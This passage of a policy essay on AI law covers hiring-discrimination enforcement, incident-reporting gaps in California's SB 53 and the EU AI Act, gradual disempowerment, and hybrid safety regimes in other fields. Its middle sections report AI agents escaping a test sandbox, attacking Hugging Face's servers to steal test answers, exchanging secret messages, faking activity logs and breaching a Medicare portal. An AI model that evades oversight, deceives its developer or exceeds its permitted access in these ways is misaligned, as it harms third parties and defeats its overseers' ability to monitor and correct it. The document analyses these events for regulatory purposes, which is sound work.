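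Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city department responsible. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 among the same companies. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75 percent of them never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

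### Lawsuits, outcome data and investigations

Collective lawsuits address the threshold problem because thousands of people can share the cost of a case. Robodebt's victims recovered far more together than most could have alone. A lawsuit against a software supplier can also cover many employers at once. In *Mobley v. Workday*, older applicants say that Workday's screening software discriminated against them by age. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that a federal court in California let the case proceed as a collective action in May 2025. The order was preliminary and did not decide whether the software discriminates. But according to *Pramana* (2026), the court has accepted that a supplier can be liable as an "agent" of the employers that use its product.

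Someone still has to suspect discrimination before suing. In an earlier American case, software used by the tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected older applicants. One of them discovered this by reapplying with a later date of birth and getting an interview. Reapplying this way can reveal a fixed age limit, but it would rarely expose a gap of two percentage points between groups. In Europe, the AI Act allows consumer groups to bring collective actions over breaches. This could help borrowers, but job applicants probably don't count as consumers.

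Requiring companies to report outcomes would do more to close the knowledge gap. American mortgage lenders already have to report applicants' race and sex and whether they got a loan, and researchers and regulators use these records to look for discrimination. A similar rule for hiring software could require suppliers to give a regulator the result of every application, along with the job, the employer and the applicant's group. The regulator could then pool data from small employers to detect bias like the invented program's, and analyze each job separately to detect the kind that Bommasani and colleagues found.

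Such a rule would create large databases of sensitive information, and many applicants would still refuse to state their race. It also would not show directly who was wrongly rejected, because employers do not see how rejected applicants would have performed, just as banks do not see whether refused borrowers would have repaid. A regulator could first look for differences in selection rates between groups, then ask the supplier to show that its test predicts good work.

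Audits could use the same data, but they need a wider scope than New York's. The Barcelona study shows the value of following applicants through the whole process, including decisions by staff. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive of audits and checks for more kinds of discrimination. I would add a duty to act on bad results, because publication alone puts little pressure on an employer whose applicants have no better options.

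Regulators also need the power to investigate without a complaint. New York's department depends on complaints from job seekers, who usually can't tell whether the law applies to the software that rejected them. Unlike parents, the Dutch Data Protection Authority could demand the records that revealed the use of nationality. But it investigated only after years of harm and press coverage, so a power to investigate works best when officials also have data to help them decide where to look. Drawing on environmental law, Smuha similarly proposes a public body to monitor AI's effects on society and a right to challenge public decisions without proof of personal harm. Unequal treatment is easier to monitor this way than damage to democracy or the rule of law, which has no measure comparable to a rejection rate.

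### Are catastrophe laws narrow on purpose?

Supporters of SB 53 can reasonably answer that it was never meant to deal with hiring, and that a law shouldn't be faulted for failing to prevent harms outside its purpose. A narrow law also places duties on the few companies that can address the danger, and it is easier to pass than a law that tries to cover everything. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) describes SB 53 as part of a wider trend in which other state bills deal with companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. This defence works only if other laws cover what SB 53 leaves out.

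Most of the laws needed to catch small, widespread rights violations in hiring already exist. The federal Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination by race and sex, including practices that have unjustified discriminatory effects nobody intended. California's civil rights regulator adopted rules in 2025 that apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring. Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use AI, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

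But federal protection against unintended discrimination has become weaker in practice. In April 2025 President Trump signed an order that tells federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on discriminatory effects alone. The invented hiring program would be such a case, because nobody designed it to reject one group. Victims can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws unless Congress overrides them. But without federal investigators, enforcement depends more on people who don't know they were discriminated against.

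Public benefits are harder to assess, because protection often comes from general rights to a fair procedure. Between 2013 and 2015, an automated system in Michigan wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. The state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2022 that they could seek damages under Michigan's constitution, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. The law covered the harm, but compensation averaged only about $500 per accused person and came years after many had lost wages or tax refunds.

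Rights-based AI laws also leave gaps for other statutes to fill. *The EU's AI Act at a Crossroads for Rights* (Tasioulas and Green, 2023) criticised the draft AI Act because its list of high-risk uses would miss discrimination in unlisted areas, such as an algorithm keeping ethnic minority children out of leisure centres. The final Act still relies on a list, and leisure centres are not on it. European equality law would prohibit the discrimination, but the software's provider would have no duty under the high-risk rules to test for it, so the children's parents would have to discover the pattern themselves.

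## Which laws catch loss of control over AI systems?

Loss of control over an AI system differs from bias in a hiring program, which still does the job that employers bought it for. Control can be lost suddenly, when a system breaks out of its limits, or slowly, when people and institutions hand over one decision after another, often for good reasons. A law can require someone to report a sudden loss, because it happens on a particular date and usually leaves some trace, but it is hard to say what anyone would report when the loss is slow.

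### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an isolated environment without internet access. It had turned off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. The models escaped to the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Nobody appears to have told them to attack another company. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the AI agents responsible (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one.

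According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that around 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using among themselves, and that 700 joined the attack.

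OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed something irregular in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response, so the public knows much less about what OpenAI did than about what the agents did.

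### Did the lack of injuries decide the matter in California?

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. In August a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Neither statement identifies which part of the definition the break-in did not meet.

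Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the four categories require actual harm. One of these is loss of control, the obvious category for agents that escape from a test. It requires death or bodily injury, so it did not apply here because nobody was hurt.

The fourth category covers deception and does not require an injury. KQED omits it, describing the law as covering only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm. This category has three conditions, and the break-in probably met two of them. One is that a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, but METR's later finding about the faked logs suggests that they had. Another is that the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of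 test OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the text better. Under that reading, the exclusion does not cover OpenAI's test, which was designed to measure hacking rather than deception.

The last condition is that the incident shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to meet, because the break-in caused limited financial harm and fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. They add that most improvements in a model's abilities make the possible consequences somewhat more serious. But one could reasonably argue that the condition was met, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control, and hundreds of agents had just done both. The result therefore probably depended on a judgement about future risk.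 The developer makes that judgement first, and if it decides that the risk is no higher, the state may never learn that a judgement was needed.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws will have the same gap when they take effect in January 2027. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He may be right, because that bill counted a model acting without a user's request as a safety incident even if nobody was hurt. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of mass harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument.

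### Why the EU received a report

OpenAI disclosed the break-in to the EU's AI Office. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. The Act's wording supports both claims.

Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which includes events that "directly or indirectly" lead to serious harm to property, as well as those that injure people or breach rules on fundamental rights. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. A break-in at another company can therefore be reportable even if nobody gets hurt.

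It is less clear what happens when an agent escapes and does no damage. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to exchange messages in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI eventually filed a report with the European Commission. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so no reporting deadline obviously applied. The Commission would not say when it received the report.

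The other difficulty is that the reporting duty applies once a provider has put a model on the EU market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that it never released. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so a future incident involving only a research model could be a harder case for the Commission than this one.

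The Act may still cover some of these models. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, and *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the law. The Act's preamble gives this argument some support, because it exempts a company's own models only if the company uses them for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot might not qualify for this exemption.

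The Commission can also request information without settling any of this. In August it confirmed that it had sent formal requests for information about systemic risk, to more than 30 providers according to Huxiu. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These requests can cover near misses that no company had to report, but the Commission sent the first ones only after the summer's incidents had made headlines.

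### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and then announced a subpoena to OpenAI (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the suit relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair and unlawful business practices. Neither law requires a death or bodily injury.

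OpenAI has acknowledged the break-in, but no court has yet tested the state's allegations about why it happened. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and tested them without adequate safeguards. It also alleges that the company told the public its tests were strictly controlled while it missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped.

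The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It is hard to judge from the number alone how serious these incidents were, since some could have been attacks on other companies, while in others an agent might only have opened a file it was supposed to leave alone. The state says that OpenAI has refused to provide details of all the incidents it knows of. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. It also said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found.

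The state wants a court order against the practices, repayment of money that people lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, but courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of customers a company misled. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million for a single violation.

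Other laws fit the incident even less well. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that law requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack. Hugging Face might have had a claim for damages, but it chose to work with OpenAI to repair the damage instead.

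### Near misses inside laboratories

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

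Data breach laws usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach. This works badly if that organisation has not noticed the intrusion and the company whose agent broke in has no duty to report it. SB 53 would not have required a report either, unless the breach had met the conditions for deception. But if an agent had read patients' records in an EU country, this might have counted as a serious incident there, because it could have broken privacy rules. A definition that includes rights can so cover some losses of control that a threshold based on injuries misses.

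California's SB 53 applies from the start of training, but most of its incident categories require someone to be hurt. The EU's AI Act doesn't require an injury, but its reporting duty applies only to models on the market. If an unreleased model escapes from a laboratory and hurts nobody, its developer may not have to report the escape under either law. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

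Waiting for injuries also wastes information. Suppose a company's agents escape their limits 80 times in a year, and each escape has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone. There is a 92 percent chance that nobody gets hurt, in which case a regulator relying on an injury-based rule would receive no reports, even if the escapes were becoming more frequent or more serious.

SB 53 gives California some information about what happens inside laboratories by requiring large developers to send summaries of their internal risk assessments. These are usually due every three months, but the rule, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* quotes, lets a developer use another reasonable schedule. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty to report assessments can discourage companies from making them, unless the law also sets a minimum standard for how they assess risk.

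A duty to report every near miss could also overwhelm a regulator with reports of tests that went as planned, because laboratories deliberately provoke bad behaviour. KQED reports that in April 2026 a researcher asked an early Mythos model, made by Anthropic, to escape from a sealed environment and get in touch. The model did so, which made the test a success, but it then went further than the researcher had asked, and a regulator would want to hear about that. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology, or that reveal a security failure. They suggest that companies could report less urgent events periodically, in anonymous and aggregated form. METR has proposed that companies log all such misbehaviour and investigate the most serious cases in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face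 incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Even a well-drafted reporting duty would cover only the incidents that developers notice. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own servers, and outside researchers found the agents on the German wiki. A reporting law therefore also needs a rule on monitoring, because without one, companies that watch their agents less closely will have fewer incidents to report.

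### Gradual disempowerment

Loss of control can happen slowly, without a model escaping. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues start from the fact that economies and governments have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Because people can strike, refuse to pay or desert, even a harsh government has some reason to keep them content.

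AI could remove that reason one step at a time. A company that keeps human staff may have higher costs than its rivals, and a ministry that keeps them may work more slowly, so each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would depend less on its citizens' work and have less need to listen to them. Those companies could use their profits to lobby for laws that speed up the replacement of people, and news and entertainment made by AI could make it seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence over all these institutions, and perhaps even their ability to meet their basic needs, without any AI system being hostile or disobedient.

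Obedient AI systems would not be enough to protect us. People could ask them to look after their interests and warn them of trouble, but Kulveit and colleagues answer that a system that faithfully serves its owner will also help the owner compete. A chief executive might regret replacing all the company's staff and do it anyway, because competitors will. This argument does not show that the process is unstoppable. Governments have restricted child labour and pollution even though both gave companies a competitive advantage.

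It is also doubtful that political power depends so heavily on work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they vote, own property and get much attention from politicians. But they live in societies where most younger adults work and expect to retire one day, so we can't infer from them what would happen if hardly anyone's work was needed. Oil states are a closer comparison. Several Gulf monarchies collect little tax from their citizens and give them little say in government. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government doesn't depend on its people for money. This is weak evidence, since Norway still needs its workers.

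### Accumulative risk

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes "decisive" risks, where an extremely capable AI system causes a sudden catastrophe, from "accumulative" risks, where many smaller harms weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario combines manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. Unlike in gradual disempowerment, where everything may appear to work well, people would notice many of these harms as they happened, but they might not notice how the harms were combining.

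The argument depends on how the effects of different AI problems combine. Suppose a country has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapse each year, and any one of five AI problems alone would raise it to 2 in 1,000. If the effects add up, all five raise the chance to 6 in 1,000. If each problem doubles the existing risk, they raise it to 32 in 1,000. A regulator that examined only one problem and assumed the others were absent would estimate an increase of 1 in 1,000 in either case.

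Nobody has measured which of these is closer to the truth, and Kasirzadeh supports the argument with a scenario and ideas from the study of complex systems. Societies also repair themselves. For example, a wave of AI-assisted fraud might lead banks to improve their checks, which would make the next cyberattack less harmful, so the effects would partly cancel instead of multiplying. And if every privacy violation might contribute to the end of civilisation, the theory gives a regulator little help in choosing which one to deal with first. Still, it gives regulators a reason to ask whether harms that look separate are weakening the same institutions.

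### Would any current law register a slow loss of control?

Suppose a city starts using an AI system in 2027 to assess applications for building permits. At first officials read every recommendation carefully. By 2030 they overrule one in 500. By 2035 the officials who knew how to judge an application have retired, and the city has not trained replacements. Most residents are pleased, because permits arrive in days instead of months. Thousands of other public bodies have done something similar.

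No reportable incident has occurred, and the system has stayed within its limits and broken no rules. A resident who was refused a permit might be able to appeal, but success would change only that decision, and most people who have given up influence have no complaint. An association could try to sue on everyone's behalf, as the older Swiss women did over climate change, but the European Court of Human Rights relaxed its rules specifically for climate cases. The city still holds elections, so its residents would struggle to show that it had taken away their political rights.

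The thresholds in American frontier laws do not help either, because they are based on computing operations, revenue, casualties and property damage, none of which measures how many decisions people have handed over. The EU's definition of systemic risk is more promising, because it includes foreseeable negative effects on "society as a whole". But each provider assesses its own models, and if 20 companies supply the systems, each could reasonably conclude that its contribution is small.

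Some existing rules could slow the handover of decisions to AI. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires trained human overseers, who must be aware of people's tendency to trust automated recommendations too much. But building permits are not on the list of high-risk uses, and the rule applies to each system separately, so it doesn't limit how many kinds of decision a city hands over. Overruling one recommendation in 500 may also be sensible if the system is good. The Council of Europe's convention goes further in principle because it calls for governments to assess AI's risks to democracy, but it sets no level of risk at which they must act.

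A law on this problem would probably have to rely on regular measurements instead of incident reports. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to develop measures of how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and government. A city could start much more simply, by recording how often its officials overrule the system and having them assess permits without it for one week a year. The week without it would be worth doing even if gradual disempowerment never happens, because the system will sometimes break down.

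## Have regimes that combine both aims worked in other fields?

None of the AI laws described so far covers all three kinds of harm. A country that wants to protect individuals and prevent catastrophes therefore needs a hybrid regime, which can be one law with two parts or several laws under different authorities. Governments have run such regimes for decades in industrial safety, finance and public health.

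A hybrid regime works if both halves have measurable results and neither deprives the other of money, staff or authority. Without measurement, a government can neglect one half for years before anyone notices. The halves also often compete for the same inspectors, budget and political attention. Passing this test doesn't prove that a regime caused good results, since explosions and bank failures have many causes.

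The comparison with AI is also loose. A limit on any one person's risk of dying in an explosion spreads danger fairly, but it isn't a right to equal treatment or an explanation. Finance is a closer comparison, because some of the same customers now deal with credit-scoring software.

### Two limits for one chemical plant

Dutch authorities use two standards to decide whether a chemical plant or fuel depot is safe enough for the people living nearby. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an online engineering textbook, describes both.

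The first standard covers individual risk, which is the yearly probability that an accident would kill an unprotected person who never left a particular spot. Engineers multiply the probability of an accident by the chance that it would kill someone there. The limit for homes and schools is 1 in a million a year (10⁻⁶). Someone exposed to that much risk for a lifetime would lose about one day of life expectancy.

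The second standard covers group risk. For any number of deaths *N*, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least *N* people should stay below

10⁻³ / *N*²

This gives 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000. An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be 100 times rarer, whereas a rule based only on expected deaths would require it to be ten times rarer. The formula is stricter because the public reacts more strongly to 1,000 deaths in one explosion than to 1,000 separate deaths on the roads.

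Suppose a plant has a tank of toxic gas with a 1 in 2 million chance of rupturing each year. Four hundred people live nearby, and a rupture would kill half of them. Each resident's risk is 1 in 4 million a year, well within the individual limit. But the benchmark for 200 deaths is 1 in 40 million, and the plant's risk is 20 times higher. The company could meet the benchmark by making a rupture 20 times less likely. The town could also have kept homes away from the plant, because the same tank would meet the benchmark with fewer than 90 residents nearby.

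The individual limit can protect people whom the group standard misses. Suppose a couple live alone beside a tank that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year and would certainly kill them both. Each faces ten times the risk that the individual limit permits. The group standard would not help them, because its formula allows an accident with two deaths as often as once in 4,000 years, and in practice Dutch authorities count only accidents that kill ten or more.

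The two standards differ in legal force. The individual limit became binding in 2004, four years after a fireworks depot exploded in a residential part of Enschede and killed 23 people. The group standard is only a benchmark. An authority can approve a plant that exceeds it, but must justify any group risk it accepts, even one below the benchmark. A town that wants new housing can therefore accept a higher group risk, but it can't place a home where the individual risk is too high. The Environment Act, in force since 2024, kept group risk but reorganised it around "attention areas" near hazardous sites. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020) explained this change to local officials in advance.

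Dutch engineers designing flood defences calculate the acceptable chance of a flood in three ways, based on individual risk, group risk and economic cost. If the results differ, they can adopt the strictest. In TU Delft's example, individual risk sets the strictest limit for small areas, while group risk does so where a flood could drown many people.

The Dutch rules largely pass the test. Both standards use numbers from the same calculation, so neither lacks data, although the group standard has less authority. But these numbers are calculated risks, not counts of actual deaths, and they depend on records of how often tanks and valves fail. AI regulators have no similar records for an engineered pandemic. The formula also becomes impractical at that scale. For an event that kills a million people, it would allow a yearly frequency of 1 in 10¹⁵, and nobody could show that any technology meets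 that standard.

### Major accidents and everyday pollution

The EU's Seveso rules apply to any site that holds more than a set quantity of dangerous substances. All these sites must plan for accidents, and the riskier "upper-tier" sites also need emergency plans that cover the surrounding area. The rules also give neighbours the right to find out which hazards a site poses, comment on plans for new sites and challenge some decisions in court.

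The European Commission's *On the implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) counted 11,059 such sites in 2022. Governments reported 62 major accidents at them between 2019 and 2022, or about one a year for every 700 sites. The Commission gives a higher figure of 22 a year because it counts all 87 entries in its database, including 24 near misses. It also gives two totals for deaths, 40 in the text and 24 in a chart. Only one of the 40 people died outside the site.

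The Commission treats these figures as evidence that the directive works. They are consistent with that, but the Commission had no comparison with similar sites outside the rules, and accidents still under investigation were missing from the database. Its enforcement figures are more informative. Authorities shut down 67 sites with serious safety failings during the four years, but 21 percent of emergency plans had gone more than three years without a test, which governments mostly blamed on the COVID-19 pandemic.

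A separate EU directive covers routine industrial emissions. Most member states allow inspectors to check compliance with both directives in a joint visit, so the two halves of the regime can share staff. A 2024 revision of the emissions directive requires member states to let people claim compensation if illegal emissions damage their health.

In the United States, a single section of the Clean Air Act has covered both kinds of harm since 1990. One part limits routine emissions of toxic pollutants. EPA first sets limits based on what the cleanest plants achieve, then checks how much cancer risk remains for the most exposed person. It usually treats a lifetime risk of 100 in a million as the highest acceptable. Over 70 years, that is about 1.4 in a million a year, close to the Dutch limit for accidents.

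The other part of the section covers accidental releases. A company that stores more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical must analyse the worst possible release, run a prevention programme and give EPA a plan. Here too, a list can omit a dangerous chemical. In 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. The chemical was not on EPA's list, and EPA did not add it when it tightened the rules in 2017.

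Both halves have measurable results. EPA estimates that toxic emissions fell by about three quarters between 1990 and 2017. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) counts 147 reported accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023. The number of regulated sites also fell, from 12,396 to 11,510, but the accident rate dropped from 1.2 to 0.7 per 100 sites.

Despite these numbers, people still disagree about how strict the accident rules should be. EPA tightened them in 2017, loosened them in 2019 and tightened them again in 2024. In February 2026 it proposed to drop much of the 2024 version, including a requirement that existing refineries and chemical plants look for safer technology, and estimated that this would save companies about $240 million a year. It argued that the fall in accidents shows that many companies already had good prevention programmes. *EPN Comments on Accidental Release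 Prevention Requirements* (2026), by the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, objects that the figures end before the main 2024 requirements applied. It also counts 335 accidents with effects outside the site over the same ten years.

The objection is sound, since the figures can't show whether a rule that had not started would have prevented more accidents. New Jersey already required companies to consider safer technology, and EPA once hoped to learn from its record. But the relevant industries there had zero to two accidents a year, too few to tell whether the requirement helped.

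An agency that insists on proof that its rules work will tend to weaken accident prevention first. Monitors can measure a factory's daily emissions, but it may take decades of data to show that a precaution against rare explosions works. So far, though, the Clean Air Act's accident rules and its limits on routine emissions have not deprived each other of resources. President Trump's administration has weakened both, and in 2025 he exempted dozens of chemical plants and power stations from some limits on routine toxic emissions for two years.

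### Twin peaks in Australia

Overcharging customers raises a bank's profits, which can make the bank look safer. A regulator responsible for both protecting customers and keeping banks stable might therefore be tempted to overlook the overcharging. The "twin peaks" model tries to prevent this by giving each job to a separate authority.

Australia adopted the model in July 1998. According to the Council of Financial Regulators' *Regulatory Coordination*, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises the soundness of individual banks, insurers and pension funds, while the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) protects consumers and market integrity. The council brings both agencies together with the central bank and the Treasury, but it has no powers of its own.

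None of Australia's four largest banks failed in the 2008 financial crisis. In *Implementing Twin Peaks*, Jeffrey Carmichael praised the system's stability over its first 15 years, citing "remarkably few failures or frauds". He had been APRA's first chairman, so he was partly judging his own work.

Other factors could explain Australia's stability. Its banks held few American subprime mortgages, China kept buying its minerals, and the government guaranteed bank deposits and spent heavily to support the economy. APRA had failed to prevent the collapse of the insurer HIH in 2001. The Conversation's *The case for the Reserve Bank to swallow APRA* calls APRA's record mixed and questions whether anyone can know if a separate regulator made the difference in 2008.

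Praise for the low number of frauds did not last. In 2018, a Royal Commission under the former judge Kenneth Hayne heard evidence about banks and other financial companies. Some had charged customers for advice they never gave, and some had kept charging people who had died. According to the Royal Commission's *Final Report* (2019), the worst conduct was already illegal, but the authorities had often failed to enforce the law. ASIC tended to begin by asking how it could resolve a case by agreement.

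This was weak enforcement rather than a gap in the regime, since ASIC had the authority to act and APRA had not taken it away. The *Final Report* recommended keeping twin peaks and changing ASIC's culture, because moving duties to another agency would cause disruption without reducing the work. It also criticised the supervision of companies' culture and pay for focusing too narrowly on financial soundness.

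*Twin Peaks 2.0* adds another explanation, regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee. Separating the regulators doesn't prevent this, because both still deal with the same banks every week.

Harm to customers was also hard to measure. A bank's collapse is obvious, but a small monthly fee for a service never provided can go unnoticed for years, as can a biased hiring program. Australia had no public count of wronged customers to compare with the number of failed banks, so its system did not meet the first condition of the test.

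In 2014, an earlier inquiry had proposed a board to assess the regulators. The government declined, and a review panel agreed that it did not need "another regulator to regulate the regulators". Hayne recommended a similar body after the scandal, and parliament created one in 2021. *Not just a few bad apples*, in the Australian law journal LSJ, notes that Hayne also wanted APRA and ASIC to sign a memorandum on working together. Australian law now requires the two to cooperate and share information.

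### The same model in the Netherlands

The Netherlands introduced twin peaks in 2002, making the central bank responsible for stability and a separate authority responsible for conduct. In 2008 the Dutch state nationalised the Dutch parts of the bank Fortis, including its share of ABN AMRO, and put €10 billion into ING. Wayne Byres, then APRA's chairman, told the Royal Commission that the Dutch system had "essentially imploded" and that the large banks all needed rescue. This slightly overstates the damage, because Rabobank survived the crisis without state capital.

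The same model therefore had very different results in the two countries, probably more because their banks differed than because of how regulation was structured. ING had bought large amounts of risky American mortgage debt, and Fortis had strained its finances to buy part of ABN AMRO just before the crisis.

The failure of DSB, a smaller Dutch bank, shows how bad treatment of customers can threaten a bank's survival. DSB sold loans together with expensive insurance policies. In October 2009, a campaigner for its unhappy customers publicly urged people to withdraw their savings, and the bank went bankrupt within weeks. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2017), one regulator's success under twin peaks often depends on the other's. The source discusses Australia, but the point applies here as well.

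After the crisis the Dutch central bank, a stability authority, concluded that it needed to understand banks' behaviour as well as their balance sheets. It began to use organisational psychologists to study how banks made decisions. By 2015 it had carried out 52 assessments of financial companies, and it found serious problems with the culture of more than half of the boards it examined.

### America's stability council and consumer bureau

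In 2010, after the same crisis, the US Congress created a council of regulators to watch for threats to the financial system and a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to protect borrowers and other customers. The bureau's director sits on the council, so the two can share concerns. The council can cancel a bureau regulation that would endanger the banking or financial system by a two-thirds vote, though it doesn't appear to have ever used this power. The bureau has no matching power to object when a measure for stability would hurt customers.

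Both halves have some measurable results. The bureau says its work had won consumers about $21 billion in compensation and other relief by the end of 2024. The stability record is harder to judge. The United States has not had another crisis like the one in 2008, but Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, and the government protected all its depositors to stop the panic from spreading. Congress had relaxed the rules for banks of that size in 2018.

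The bureau comes close to failing the second condition, although the stability council is not responsible. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to cut off the bureau's funding and dismiss most of its staff. The bureau gets its budget from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, so that it doesn't have to ask Congress for money each year. The administration argued that the law allowed payments only from the Federal Reserve's profits, and that the Federal Reserve had none because it had been running at a loss. *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reported in September that a federal judge had found the attempt unlawful and unconstitutional. Two other judges had reached similar conclusions.

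The staff cuts are also on hold. In June 2026 a federal appeals court blocked the administration from immediately carrying out a new round. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash* (2026) puts the planned cut at about two thirds of the workforce, and Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* puts it at around half of the remaining staff. The bureau and its union then agreed to freeze layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). On 17 September a Senate committee approved Brian Johnson for the post in a party-line vote and sent his nomination to the full Senate (Williams, 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*).

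Independent funding seems to have helped because it gave the bureau's defenders a specific law to rely on in court. But a court can much more easily order the government to keep funding an agency than make the agency's leaders investigate banks.

### Outbreaks and human rights

The International Health Regulations are an attempt to combine the two aims in a single treaty. The 2005 version, which took effect in 2007, binds 196 states. They must watch for outbreaks and report dangerous ones to the World Health Organization (WHO). They must also respect people's "dignity, human rights and fundamental freedoms" when they respond.

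The reporting duty does not wait for mass casualties. A government must assess an unusual event by asking four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. For a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, it must report even a single case. California's SB 53, by contrast, usually requires a report only after an AI system has hurt someone.

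The regulations also address conflicts between health and freedom by requiring that restrictions on travellers be no more intrusive than reasonable alternatives that would protect health equally well. A government that goes beyond the WHO's advice and significantly disrupts international travel must explain its scientific reasons to the organisation.

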